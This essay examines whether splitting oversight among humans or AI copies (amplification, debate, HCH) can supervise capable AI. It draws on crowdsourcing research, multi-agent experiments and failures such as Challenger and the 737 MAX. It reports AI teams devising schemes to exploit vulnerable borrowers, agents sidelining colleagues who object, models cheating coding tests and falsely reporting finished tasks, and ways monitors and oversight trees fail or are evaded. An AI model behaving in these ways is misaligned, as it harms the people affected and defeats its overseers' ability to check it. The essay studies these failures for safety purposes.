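This excludes many arguments. A mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one false step ruins it, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check the mathematical parts. The case for aducanumab was also fragile, because it relied mainly on one successful trial out of two. Answers to many questions about a new AI system may be fragile too, since there may be only a few relevant tests and no large body of evidence to sample from.

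The theory makes other demanding assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the two systems must have similar knowledge, or the stronger one may hide things from the weaker. The theory also assumes that the person at the bottom will judge the last subclaim correctly, but Ought's judges often disagreed about steps consisting of a few short quotations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI safety research, where experts will still disagree about some subtasks. It adds that no existing protocol satisfactorily combines findings that are uncertain and have correlated errors. For instance, ten papers might each find that a model isn't plotting against its developers, but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

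*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, says that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but that nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Barnes replied that the mathematics impressed her but that she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She thought it was always possible to stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but hard to do so without also losing the honest arguments that look the same. She added that the new protocol doesn't solve the physics examples that first revealed the problem. Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed.

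There is little practical evidence yet. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to play the two roles, but the models didn't clearly improve at either. They don't regard this as a refutation, and they couldn't test obfuscation because their models never learned well enough.

### What online crowds have managed

Researchers outside AI safety have long divided work among strangers online, with some clear successes. Michael Bernstein and colleagues built Soylent (2010), a word-processor add-on that used paid online workers to shorten a user's text. Some workers marked passages that could be shorter, others rewrote them, and a third group voted out bad rewrites. This typically cut a document's length by 10% to 20%. The division mattered because, by the researchers' rule of thumb, about 30% of what such workers produce on open-ended tasks is poor.

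In CrowdForge (2011), Aniket Kittur and colleagues had one worker outline an encyclopedia article, others collect facts for each heading, and others turn the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated these articles higher on average than articles by single workers. CrowdForge is a good example of people doing useful work on small pieces, but the researchers designed the steps in advance, for tasks whose structure they already understood. Also, a clumsy paragraph in an encyclopedia article does little harm to the next one.

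Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied harder work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 workers in six online teams, where each team built a website by completing a fixed sequence of tasks. The plan helped people coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing course when they learned something the planner had not foreseen. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so fixed workflows may never handle it.

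That criticism applies only partly to amplification. H doesn't have to follow a fixed plan and can choose each subquestion after reading the previous answer. But a worker lower in the tree who realizes that the original question was a mistake can only say so in an answer and hope that the people above pass it on. The 2017 workers could discuss such problems in a group chat. In related work the same year, Valentine, Retelny, Bernstein and colleagues gave online workers job titles, a hierarchy and the power to propose changes to both. Crowds organized this way completed three complex projects, including an app for ambulance crews, but they resembled ordinary companies more than isolated workers.

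### Small groups and very large trees

Supporters of factored cognition can fairly say that these experiments don't test what they have in mind. An amplified model might draw on millions of subanswers from copies that have practised splitting questions throughout training, while Ought's participants had a few hours. Relay players took several attempts to learn that they should prepare the next person's turn instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. If ten people had solved hard problems in an hour under these rules, that would have been strong evidence for factored cognition, but their failure is only weak evidence against it.

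Trained judges would probably disagree less, and a larger tree could search a film review for the activists' ages. But a larger tree would also make obfuscation worse, because a single false step is harder to find among a million steps than among 91. The debaters needed some skill to construct the misleading arguments, so clumsiness did not cause the problem. Obfuscation is the most serious evidence against amplification from these experiments, although nobody has measured how often such arguments would arise when no one is trying to mislead.

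Irving thinks that most later experiments on this kind of oversight have been too small or too limited to detect obfuscation. In their exchange under Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies instead test whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many cases, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

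## Teams of AI models with divided roles

Ought's participants had a few hours to learn how to work on pieces of a problem. AI models can do such work thousands of times under identical instructions, and iterated amplification would use them as its workers. Experiments with AI models have tested whether dividing the work makes a model easier for people to supervise, whether teams do better work than a single model, and whether models that behave well alone still do so in a team.

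### Novels summarized in pieces

In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A person would normally have to read the novel to judge such a summary, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

A simple program cut each novel into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized batches of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole novel. People trained it by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two it had written. They worked from the novel's text when the task was to summarize a passage, but at higher levels they saw only the model's summaries from the level below. This let them quickly judge a summary of a novel they had never read.

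A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense to someone who doesn't know the characters, so the researchers also showed the model as many of its summaries of earlier passages as would fit. This relaxes the rule in factored cognition that each piece should make sense without the wider context.

The model wrote plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, and for about 5% of books it matched the quality of summaries by people. More often it left out important details or missed the broader context. In summarizing Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, one version trained only to imitate people's summaries mentioned the breast cancer of a woman called Laura, but didn't explain who she was or why she mattered to the book.

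Someone who finds a strange fact like this can trace it down the tree to the original passage. An omission is much harder to notice, because nothing in the final summary points to it. The training did little to prevent omissions, because it rewarded each summary separately. If a clue in chapter three mattered only because of the ending, the model could leave it out of that chapter's summary without losing any reward.

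The study tested divided supervision but not distillation, because the finished model still had to work through the whole tree for each new book. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the task had to be divided. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the task no longer needs a tree.

### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of work. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total reasoning, so each team member could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

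In one kind of team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinator assigned the subtasks and checked the results. The table gives the relative change in success rate for both, so −50% means the team succeeded half as often as one agent.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Isolated agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
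| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of equals who debated their answers, and teams with a coordinator whose workers could also message each other. The debaters did best at web research, but their score rose only from 31.8% to 34.7%, a relative gain of 9.2%. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning, by 39% to 70%. Averaged across all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

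Financial analysis suits a team because it splits into nearly independent parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third looks at their operations. In the *Minecraft* tasks, though, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, even though the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

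Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work the mistakes caused, not how many answers were wrong. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% of tasks for isolated agents, 54% for coordinated teams and 53% for single agents.

The coordinator was most useful for catching omissions. About 24% of the time, isolated agents failed to use facts established earlier, and a coordinator cut this to 8%. But coordinated teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The isolated agents' results are probably worse than they had to be, because their answers were joined without even a vote, which is about the weakest way to combine them. The figures for software repair and command-line tasks are rough, because each combination faced only 20 problems.

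The equal budgets make this a harder test than amplification has to pass. Christiano and colleagues need several copies of a model to do better than one copy, and each of them can use as much computation as the single copy does. Kim's teams had to beat one agent that could spend the whole budget itself. Their losses on planning show that coordination is expensive, but not that a team with more to spend would also fail. (OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had vastly more.)

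Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, which is a reason to expect less benefit from teams on any given task as models improve. This matters less for amplification, which is meant for questions the current model can't yet answer alone.

In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks. For all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. This is mildly encouraging for amplification, where H will eventually have to coordinate copies of a model more capable than H. But an answer to a web search is often easy to recognize once somebody has found it, and a weak coordinator may do much worse when the workers' answers are hard to check.

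### A million moves, one at a time

A strictly sequential task can be divided if each step passes on everything the next one needs. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is as sequential as anything in *Minecraft*, yet the system that Meyerson and colleagues built made more than a million correct moves in a row. The difference seems to lie in how each system divided the work. Kim's planning teams split it by role, so the agents used their budget communicating with one another. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately avoided human jobs such as analyst or manager, and instead split the puzzle into single moves in advance. Each call to the model passed on exactly what the next one needed, since the state of the puzzle is just the position of 20 disks, which fits into a short message.

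Small steps also made voting work. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, a call that makes a batch of 70 moves gets them all right only about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). Voting on whole batches could then pick a wrong answer if the mistaken calls tended to agree. Voting on each move let Meyerson and colleagues succeed with fairly small models, while leading models of 2025 working alone rarely got past six disks, or 63 moves.

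### Good agents in a worse team

A team can complete its task and still break rules that each of its members would follow alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 12 tasks and five models. They compared what a model did alone with what several copies of it did in different roles.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal for the client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had penalized a company, so that an obvious way to make money was also harmful. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code.

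The researchers gave the single agent a fair chance to consider several points of view, as a team would. In the consulting tasks, its instructions listed the same roles, and it had to simulate a discussion among them before writing the proposal. Unlike the team members, though, it had access to all the points of view at once.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept extending their debts. Anthropic's Opus 4.1, working alone, refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding such customers by postcode, encouraging them to refinance, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business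 and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

The ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. Other AI models assigned the score on a seven-point scale. Across the ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a nearly perfect score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

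AI graders might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. They were online workers without special training in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap came from the AI graders.

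The business score is more doubtful because its rubric penalized proposals for turning to "a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem". An agent that declined to exploit poor borrowers was therefore bound to score badly, so "more effective" on these tasks partly means more willing to do what the client asked.

### How the teams lost the constraint

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that dividing the work had often kept agents from noticing the ethical question. An agent assigned to project the bank's revenue could do so without asking where the revenue came from. Agents working alone almost always considered the ethics explicitly, because they had to deal with the whole request.

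In the clearest example, the software team had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, with no more than 5% misinformation. In one run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. The team's recommendations contained 88% misinformation. The single agent also exceeded the limit, but with 20%.

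That ranking would have made sense in a tool that sends suspicious articles to a moderator, so the programmer may have misunderstood what the list was for. As with the railway approved on two different timetables, both pieces of work look reasonable until somebody compares them.

Some agents in the consultancy saw the problem and objected. Other agents ignored the objectors' emails, or stopped writing to them and continued with colleagues who were willing to help. By the time the communication director wrote the proposal, most of the material came from agents who had gone along with the plan. Thiokol's managers similarly left their engineers out of the final decision on *Challenger*, although those engineers had at least been in the room.

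Other agents were too helpful to their colleagues. When a colleague suggested something unethical, they added warnings or a compliance plan instead of rejecting it. These additions stayed in the final proposal and made the scheme easier to defend.

Colleagues who reviewed the work did not reliably catch these problems. In another run of the news task, a programmer who had no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized it. The colleague whose approval it needed had written a more balanced strategy, but approved this one without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new code fitted with their own.

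Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that simple remedies based on review failed to close the gap, but they describe no experiment that tested such remedies. In their conclusion, they leave monitors and rules for the whole organization to future work. Their evidence shows that the ordinary peer review built into the software team was weak, but not that a better reviewer would fail.

An amplified model could lose a constraint in the same way. "Which customers refinance most often?" is a harmless question, and a copy that sees nothing else has no reason to refuse it. H would have to repeat the constraint in every subquestion it might affect, or check the combined answer against it at the end. Repeating it uses some of each worker's limited context, and H may not know in advance which subquestions it will affect.

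### A newer model and a smaller gap

Changing the structure of the consultancy made little difference. The researchers sampled 90 versions with between three and 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and none solved the problem. The choice of model had a large effect, as the next table shows by comparing Opus 4.1, from August 2025, with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each figure is the change in score when a team replaces a single agent.

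| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | no clear change | +0.09 | no clear change |

On the consulting and hospital tasks, teams of Opus 4.5 agents were nearly as ethical as the model working alone, though they still produced a few very unethical proposals. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had added training for agents, since the company had tested this model's safety specifically in tasks involving email. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, so teams still behaved less ethically than the model alone.

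The teams' business advantage disappeared along with most of the ethics gap. This would make sense if both scores on these tasks largely measured whether the models pursued the profitable but harmful plan. It also suggests that the older teams succeeded more because they pursued harmful plans than because they worked together better.

Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had none, because it scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. The test is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, since OpenAI did not train it on Claude's constitution. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse at business than single agents.

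Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic situations in which a model follows its developer's rules when working alone but not as part of an organization. They chose tasks in which profit conflicts with the rules, and they don't claim that every model behaves worse in a team or that their scores settle what is ethical. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 4.5, and they may well do better. But someone would have to test them in teams to find out, because the single agents' nearly perfect scores didn't predict how the Opus 4.1 teams would behave.

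### Critics with the power to say no

Reviewers may do better if checking is their only job and nobody can overrule them. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which their company, Isotopes AI, runs for financial analysis. A planner lists what a good result must contain, and the user approves the plan before work begins. Some agents then write code to analyse the data. Separate critics, which run on other companies' models, judge the code, the charts and the final result, and any critic can reject the work and send it back.

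This differs from Shen's software team in ways that ought to help. The critics have written criteria from the start, they have no code of their own to finish, and the other agents can't bypass them.

In 130 of 522 customer sessions, the work passed at the first attempt. In another 351, critics sent it back at least once and the user did not reject the result. Users rejected the results of the other 41, or 7.9%. The company therefore reports a success rate of 92.1%, but this counts any result the user didn't reject as a success, even if it contained an error that neither the critics nor the user noticed. The researchers couldn't tell how often critics rejected correct work, so some of the retries in those 351 sessions may have been unnecessary. Retries accounted for 39% of what customers paid for the sessions that needed them.

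The critics were much better at judging parts than the whole. Those that examined code and charts made 344 of the 351 rescues. Problems in another 48 sessions got past them, and the final critic, which compared the finished result with the user's request, caught seven of these. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that the other 41 mostly involved ambiguous requests, matters of taste or unusual cases, and that no critic had the information to recognize them. This may be right, but such problems also remain when every part works as specified and the specification is wrong.

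In one small experiment, agents had to match nine invoices with a company's expense records and find a $40 discrepancy, a task with a known answer. The team got this right in 18 of 20 attempts and a single agent in 6 of 10. If the two were equally accurate, the team would lead by at least this much about 8% of the time, so the result suggests the team is more accurate but isn't strong evidence. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones.

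An experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite, also supports a separate check. The researchers planted faulty agents in teams with different structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. This agrees with Kim's finding that a coordinator limits the damage from mistakes.

These results don't contradict Shen's, because they measure whether the work is correct, not whether it is acceptable. A critic that checks a loan proposal for arithmetic and completeness would approve a well-calculated plan to exploit poor borrowers. To stop that plan, somebody would have to add fairness to borrowers to the written criteria, or give a critic the whole proposal and the authority to reject it for unlisted reasons.

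### Copies that go wrong together

Later work in 2026 adds a reason to choose the critics carefully. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews several cases in which groups of agents caused harm. Anderson argues that a group often lacks safety properties that each of its members has, and cites Shen's experiments as one example. The incidents are weaker evidence than the experiments, as Anderson partly acknowledges, because the agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving.

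Anderson also warns that if something about a situation leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies in the same situation will probably misbehave too. Anderson therefore recommends always using a different model to monitor the group, ideally one from a different family.

There is less reason to mix models among the workers than to use a different model as the monitor. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that coordinated teams of mixed models had a success rate 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Teams that debated as equals gained only two points from mixing. A developer might reasonably use copies of the best model to do the work and a different model to check it.

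Even a different monitor can become less reliable if developers train the agents against it. Anderson points out that when bad behaviour still earns a high reward, penalizing the agents whenever a monitor detects it may teach them to misbehave more subtly. Amplification creates a similar pressure if H rewards answers for looking right.

The copies of X that answer H's subquestions are all the same model by design, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. H is different from them and can notice when they all make the same mistake. But in the 2018 version, another model took H's place, and if developers build it and X from the same base model, it may miss the mistakes X makes.

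## Whether human organizations are evidence about amplification

Human organizations are evidence about amplification only where they succeeded or failed for reasons that would also apply to copies of an AI model. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while the people in an audit firm or a regulator make more varied ones. Those people also have careers to protect and rival departments, which the copies don't have.

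### What separated success from failure

Dividing the work succeeded best in mathematics, where Lean can check each lemma separately and also check whether the lemmas together imply the theorem. The FDA's manufacturing reviewers had a similar advantage, because whether a factory makes a sterile antibody is a yes-or-no question whose answer doesn't depend on the clinical trial results.

Something different was missing in each failure. EY could have reliably checked Wirecard's cash by asking the bank, but didn't. The FDA's reviewers had no agreed way to weigh a failed trial of aducanumab against a successful one. NASA's senior managers had authority over the whole launch but saw summaries that left out the doubts about the O-rings. Nobody at Boeing or the FAA had the job of assessing MCAS all the way from the sensor to the pilot.

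These failures had little to do with a shortage of checks, since *Challenger* had passed four levels of review and the 737 MAX had 93 certification plans. In three of the four cases, one competent person with all the evidence could probably have seen the danger. The exception is aducanumab, where the reviewers saw the results of both trials and still disagreed. In factored cognition, nobody sees all the evidence, so these cases count against it on this point.

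The sample is biased, though, because investigators write long reports about disasters and hardly anyone studies a division of labour that works. The cases show how divided oversight can fail but not how often it does.

### The argument from scarce interfaces

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks HCH would fail for the same reasons human organizations do. In 2022 he called it an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work. He warned readers that he was ranting and that his considered opinions were usually kinder, but the argument is serious.

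Supporters of HCH say that everyone in it would be trying to help the person at the top. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. Intelligence agencies gather information to support one leader's decisions, which is much the same purpose as HCH's, and he thinks they are no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies. He also worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

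He attributes this to a scarcity of good interfaces. People can use a good way of splitting a problem once somebody has found it, as they do on production lines, but they are bad at finding new ones. In its early days the rocket company SpaceX divided responsibility among structures, avionics, propulsion and launch, according to a contributor to *How to partition teams to move fast?*. The company could base that split on decades of experience with which parts of a rocket affect one another, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system.

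Anyone who could reliably find good ways to split up new problems would make a great deal of money, so Wentworth takes the scarcity of such people as evidence that the task is hard. In his example, a business owner needs a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, so between them they have all the necessary knowledge. Yet Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better contract. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong reasons to solve it.

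The example also implies a prediction about AI. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, proposed experiments called sandwiching, in which people without expert knowledge work with a model that has it and try to match an expert's work. Wentworth likes the idea but thinks ordinary businesses have already shown how such experiments will turn out.

He also argues that adding workers can't supply some kinds of knowledge. If H can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, H probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. If H's original question doesn't express what H wants, no worker further down the chain can know that. Software engineers often build the wrong thing even after hearing a full explanation of what the boss wants.

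A few successful examples of dividing work don't answer this argument. To align an advanced AI, people would have to split many subproblems, then split the pieces. A single subproblem that they can't split without losing something crucial could ruin the result. If there are 200 subproblems and people have a 99% chance of being able to split each one, the chance that they can split all 200 is about 13% (0.99^200).

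That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. A subproblem that nobody can split is not an obstacle if one worker can solve it whole, and distillation is supposed to increase what one worker can do. But the result then depends on X's judgement of the whole subproblem, which H cannot easily check.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. At the engineer's last job, the same person might sketch the algorithms, read the laser specifications and work out what users needed. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm. The engineer thought that replacing those ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

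Researchers outside AI safety are more positive about dividing up thought. Miton and Jackson, whose work Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, argue that many technologies would never have developed without it. Almost anyone can drive a car because the controls hide how the engine works. The driver understands less, but Miton considers that a worthwhile trade. A checker can't make that trade so easily, because the fault may be in the hidden part.

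### Whether shared goals would remove the problem

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that Wentworth was relying on intuitions about people who want different things. Economists attribute most inefficiency to such conflicts of interest. A monopolist, for example, raises its price and loses some customers who would have paid more than the product cost to make. If the monopolist and its customers shared one goal, it would sell to those people too. Dai argued that without conflicting interests, most such inefficiencies would disappear from economists' models, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist.

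Dai added that organizations have to limit how many people they use, whereas HCH has unlimited free labour and can add more coordinators. Dai is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, and claimed only that Wentworth had not shown why shared goals and free labour would not be enough.

Wentworth gave some weight to the point about coordinators. If hiring more of them solved the problem, he would expect organizations to spend far more on them than they do, which suggests that each additional coordinator soon adds little. But he acknowledged that good coordinators are very expensive, and that managers may hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence.

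Sorting the four failures by Dai's distinction gives some support to both of them:

| Case | What conflicting interests explain | What sincere checkers could still have got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | People in and around the company supplied false evidence | EY relied on the trustee's documents instead of asking the bank |
| Aducanumab | Biogen helped write the advisers' briefing document | Two disciplines gave the failed trial different weight |
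| *Challenger* | Thiokol's managers gave way to a major customer | Each review accepted a little more damage than the last |
| 737 MAX | Boeing kept a worrying simulator test from the FAA | Nobody assessed the sensor, software and pilot together |

The errors in the last column would have been enough to cause trouble in at least the aducanumab and 737 MAX cases. Even with shared goals, the FDA's statisticians and clinicians would not have known how to weigh Study 301, and Boeing's engineers would not have known that low speed was the dangerous case.

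Most of the conflicts in the table were also between the overseen party and its checkers, not among the checkers. Even if copies of X have no reason to quarrel with one another, they may not want what H wants. If they share a goal that H doesn't have, their unity makes things worse, because no copy has a reason to expose the others.

Current models do not always try sincerely to do what people ask, even though they are not paid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites the developers' own tests of two models from spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples.

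Even copies that individually mean well may behave badly together. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared amplification to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce sensible replies in it. He argued that if the whole system can converse in Chinese when the person inside can't, a system of well-meaning copies might likewise lack their good intentions.

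Yudkowsky asked Christiano what amplification would look like without the training. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass along one another's phone numbers without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but not unfair. Christiano argued that nothing in the arrangement pushes it towards bad behaviour. He did not claim that good parts guarantee a good whole. Shen's teams are some evidence against relying on his argument. Nobody trained the agents to exploit poor borrowers, although the client's wish for profit did push them that way.

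### Credit, blame and persuasive messages

Wentworth had read the same economics as Dai and concluded that credit assignment was a major obstacle. Credit assignment means working out which people or decisions deserve credit for a success or blame for a failure. Economists usually treat it as a problem of incentives, but he thinks information matters at least as much. For instance, a price shows how much of other people's effort something uses up, which is worth knowing even if everyone has the same goal.

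Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which outings were safe, though they trusted each other completely. They then agreed that people could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the negotiating. The main obstacle had been that the housemates didn't know how much each outing would harm or benefit one another, rather than selfishness.

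Dai accepted that prices carry information, but replied that people with different interests also distort them. Dai thought that gathering the information might not be a great problem for HCH, where labour is free. This is a good reply if somebody in the tree has the missing information or can work it out, but it is less convincing otherwise, because a copy that unknowingly gave a wrong answer will not report the error, however much it wants to help.

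Dai then asked how Wentworth could know from human institutions that credit assignment would stay hard if nobody were trying to claim too much credit. Wentworth pointed to the startups and to the alignment research community, where he thought few people were trying to do so. He added that people instinctively play down evidence against their own answers even when they gain nothing from it. A model that imitates people might pick up that habit.

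The habit would be more dangerous in a very large tree. Wentworth imagined a worker near the bottom who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each reader passes it up, whether or not it is true. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. With enough workers writing messages, the ones that reach the top are those that readers feel most compelled to pass on.

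Suppose that every worker splits a question in two, for 20 levels, which puts about a million workers at the bottom. If one in 10,000 of them writes a message of this kind, about 100 messages start upwards. If nine in ten readers pass on such a message, it has about a 12% chance of surviving all 20 levels (0.9^20), so about a dozen reach the top. A true but duller message that only half of readers pass on reaches the top about once in a million attempts.

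With distillation, each round of training needs only one layer of delegation, and no message has to pass through 20 levels of people. But the same selection can still happen across rounds. If H accepts a persuasive false answer, X learns to give it, and X's later answers can influence H again.

Experiments would help, because a false claim that is easy to believe may still fail a test. One participant suggested a version of HCH in which the workers are scientists with a laboratory, and Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments. He thought copies of himself might notice persuasive nonsense even without experiments, but he distrusted this intuition. Most people probably believe that a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and he expected most of them to be wrong.

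### One protocol and 2^100 workers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful than Dai. He agreed that typical staff are not fully committed to their organization's goals and added two other differences between HCH and a bureaucracy.

Shah argued that, on the same budget, copies of a model could follow a much more sophisticated protocol than people could, because a single set of instructions can serve every copy. A large agency that invents an elaborate way of working has to teach it to each employee, so the cost grows with the number of staff, while a developer pays it only once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the whole approach depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. Meyerson's system is a good example of what Shah had in mind. It solved the Towers of Hanoi by sending the same carefully designed instructions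 to a model more than a million times, although the puzzle was already easy to divide.

The other difference is size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, the result of 100 rounds of amplification approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 workers, or about a million trillion trillion. Shah expects the approximation to be fairly poor, but he still thinks something so much larger than a human organization could use entirely different strategies.

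Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He granted that they might start to improve at some enormous size, but said that one could say that about anything, and he wanted a specific reason to expect it. Shah agreed that size gives no reason for optimism unless a small group of workers with 15 minutes each can already do slightly better than one worker. He was fairly confident that it could, because small teams of people often outperform individuals.

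Another participant also doubted that growth makes organizations worse. Among companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, sale price tends to rise roughly in proportion to the number of employees. Wentworth thought that success usually causes the hiring, not the reverse, and noted that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He agreed that 100 people can do more in a month than one, but doubted that they could if each person had only a small, simple task.

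The two men agreed surprisingly often on what would happen in practice. Before anyone played Ought's relay game, Shah predicted that a hard problem would take at least 50 times as long to solve in ten-minute turns. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He also thought many copies of himself would do far better than one if they had time to develop a protocol. Wentworth thought copies of himself would mostly decline to join a bureaucracy, but that a small team of them would do very well.

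Another defence of HCH is that it doesn't have to be efficient. The person at the top could send a question unaltered to many teams instead of splitting it immediately. The teams would try different approaches and criticize each other's work, as scientists do. HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Wentworth answered that the person at the top would still have to know what to check. If that person and HCH have both overlooked a crucial question, HCH's answers won't reveal the omission.

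The participant who proposed this accepted that it works less well for amplification than for HCH. Developers don't have the resources to run so many parallel teams at every step of training. They may therefore face the same pressure to save resources that Dai identified in human organizations, even though each copy takes little compute to run.

### Many ordinary thinkers and one exceptional one

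In the human cases, the people being overseen were at most somewhat more capable than the people checking them. Wirecard's managers didn't outsmart EY, which could have exposed the fraud by writing to a bank. Boeing's engineers knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, but the FAA's staff would probably have understood the danger if someone had described it to them. Amplification is meant for systems that are harder for people to understand, and 2^100 workers may not help if none of them can think of the necessary idea.

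Sceptics have asked, for example, whether HCH could know everything that Srinivasa Ramanujan knew. Ramanujan was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician famous for results that he seemed to reach by intuition. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction, a kind of nested formula, that gives the answer for every street with such a house, whatever its length.

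A tree of ordinary people could solve the puzzle as it stands. On a street of n houses, house x solves the puzzle if x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each take one value of n and test whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The worker with n = 288 would find house 204. But the workers wouldn't find Ramanujan's formula, because none of their tasks involved looking for one, and somebody would have had to think of that subquestion.

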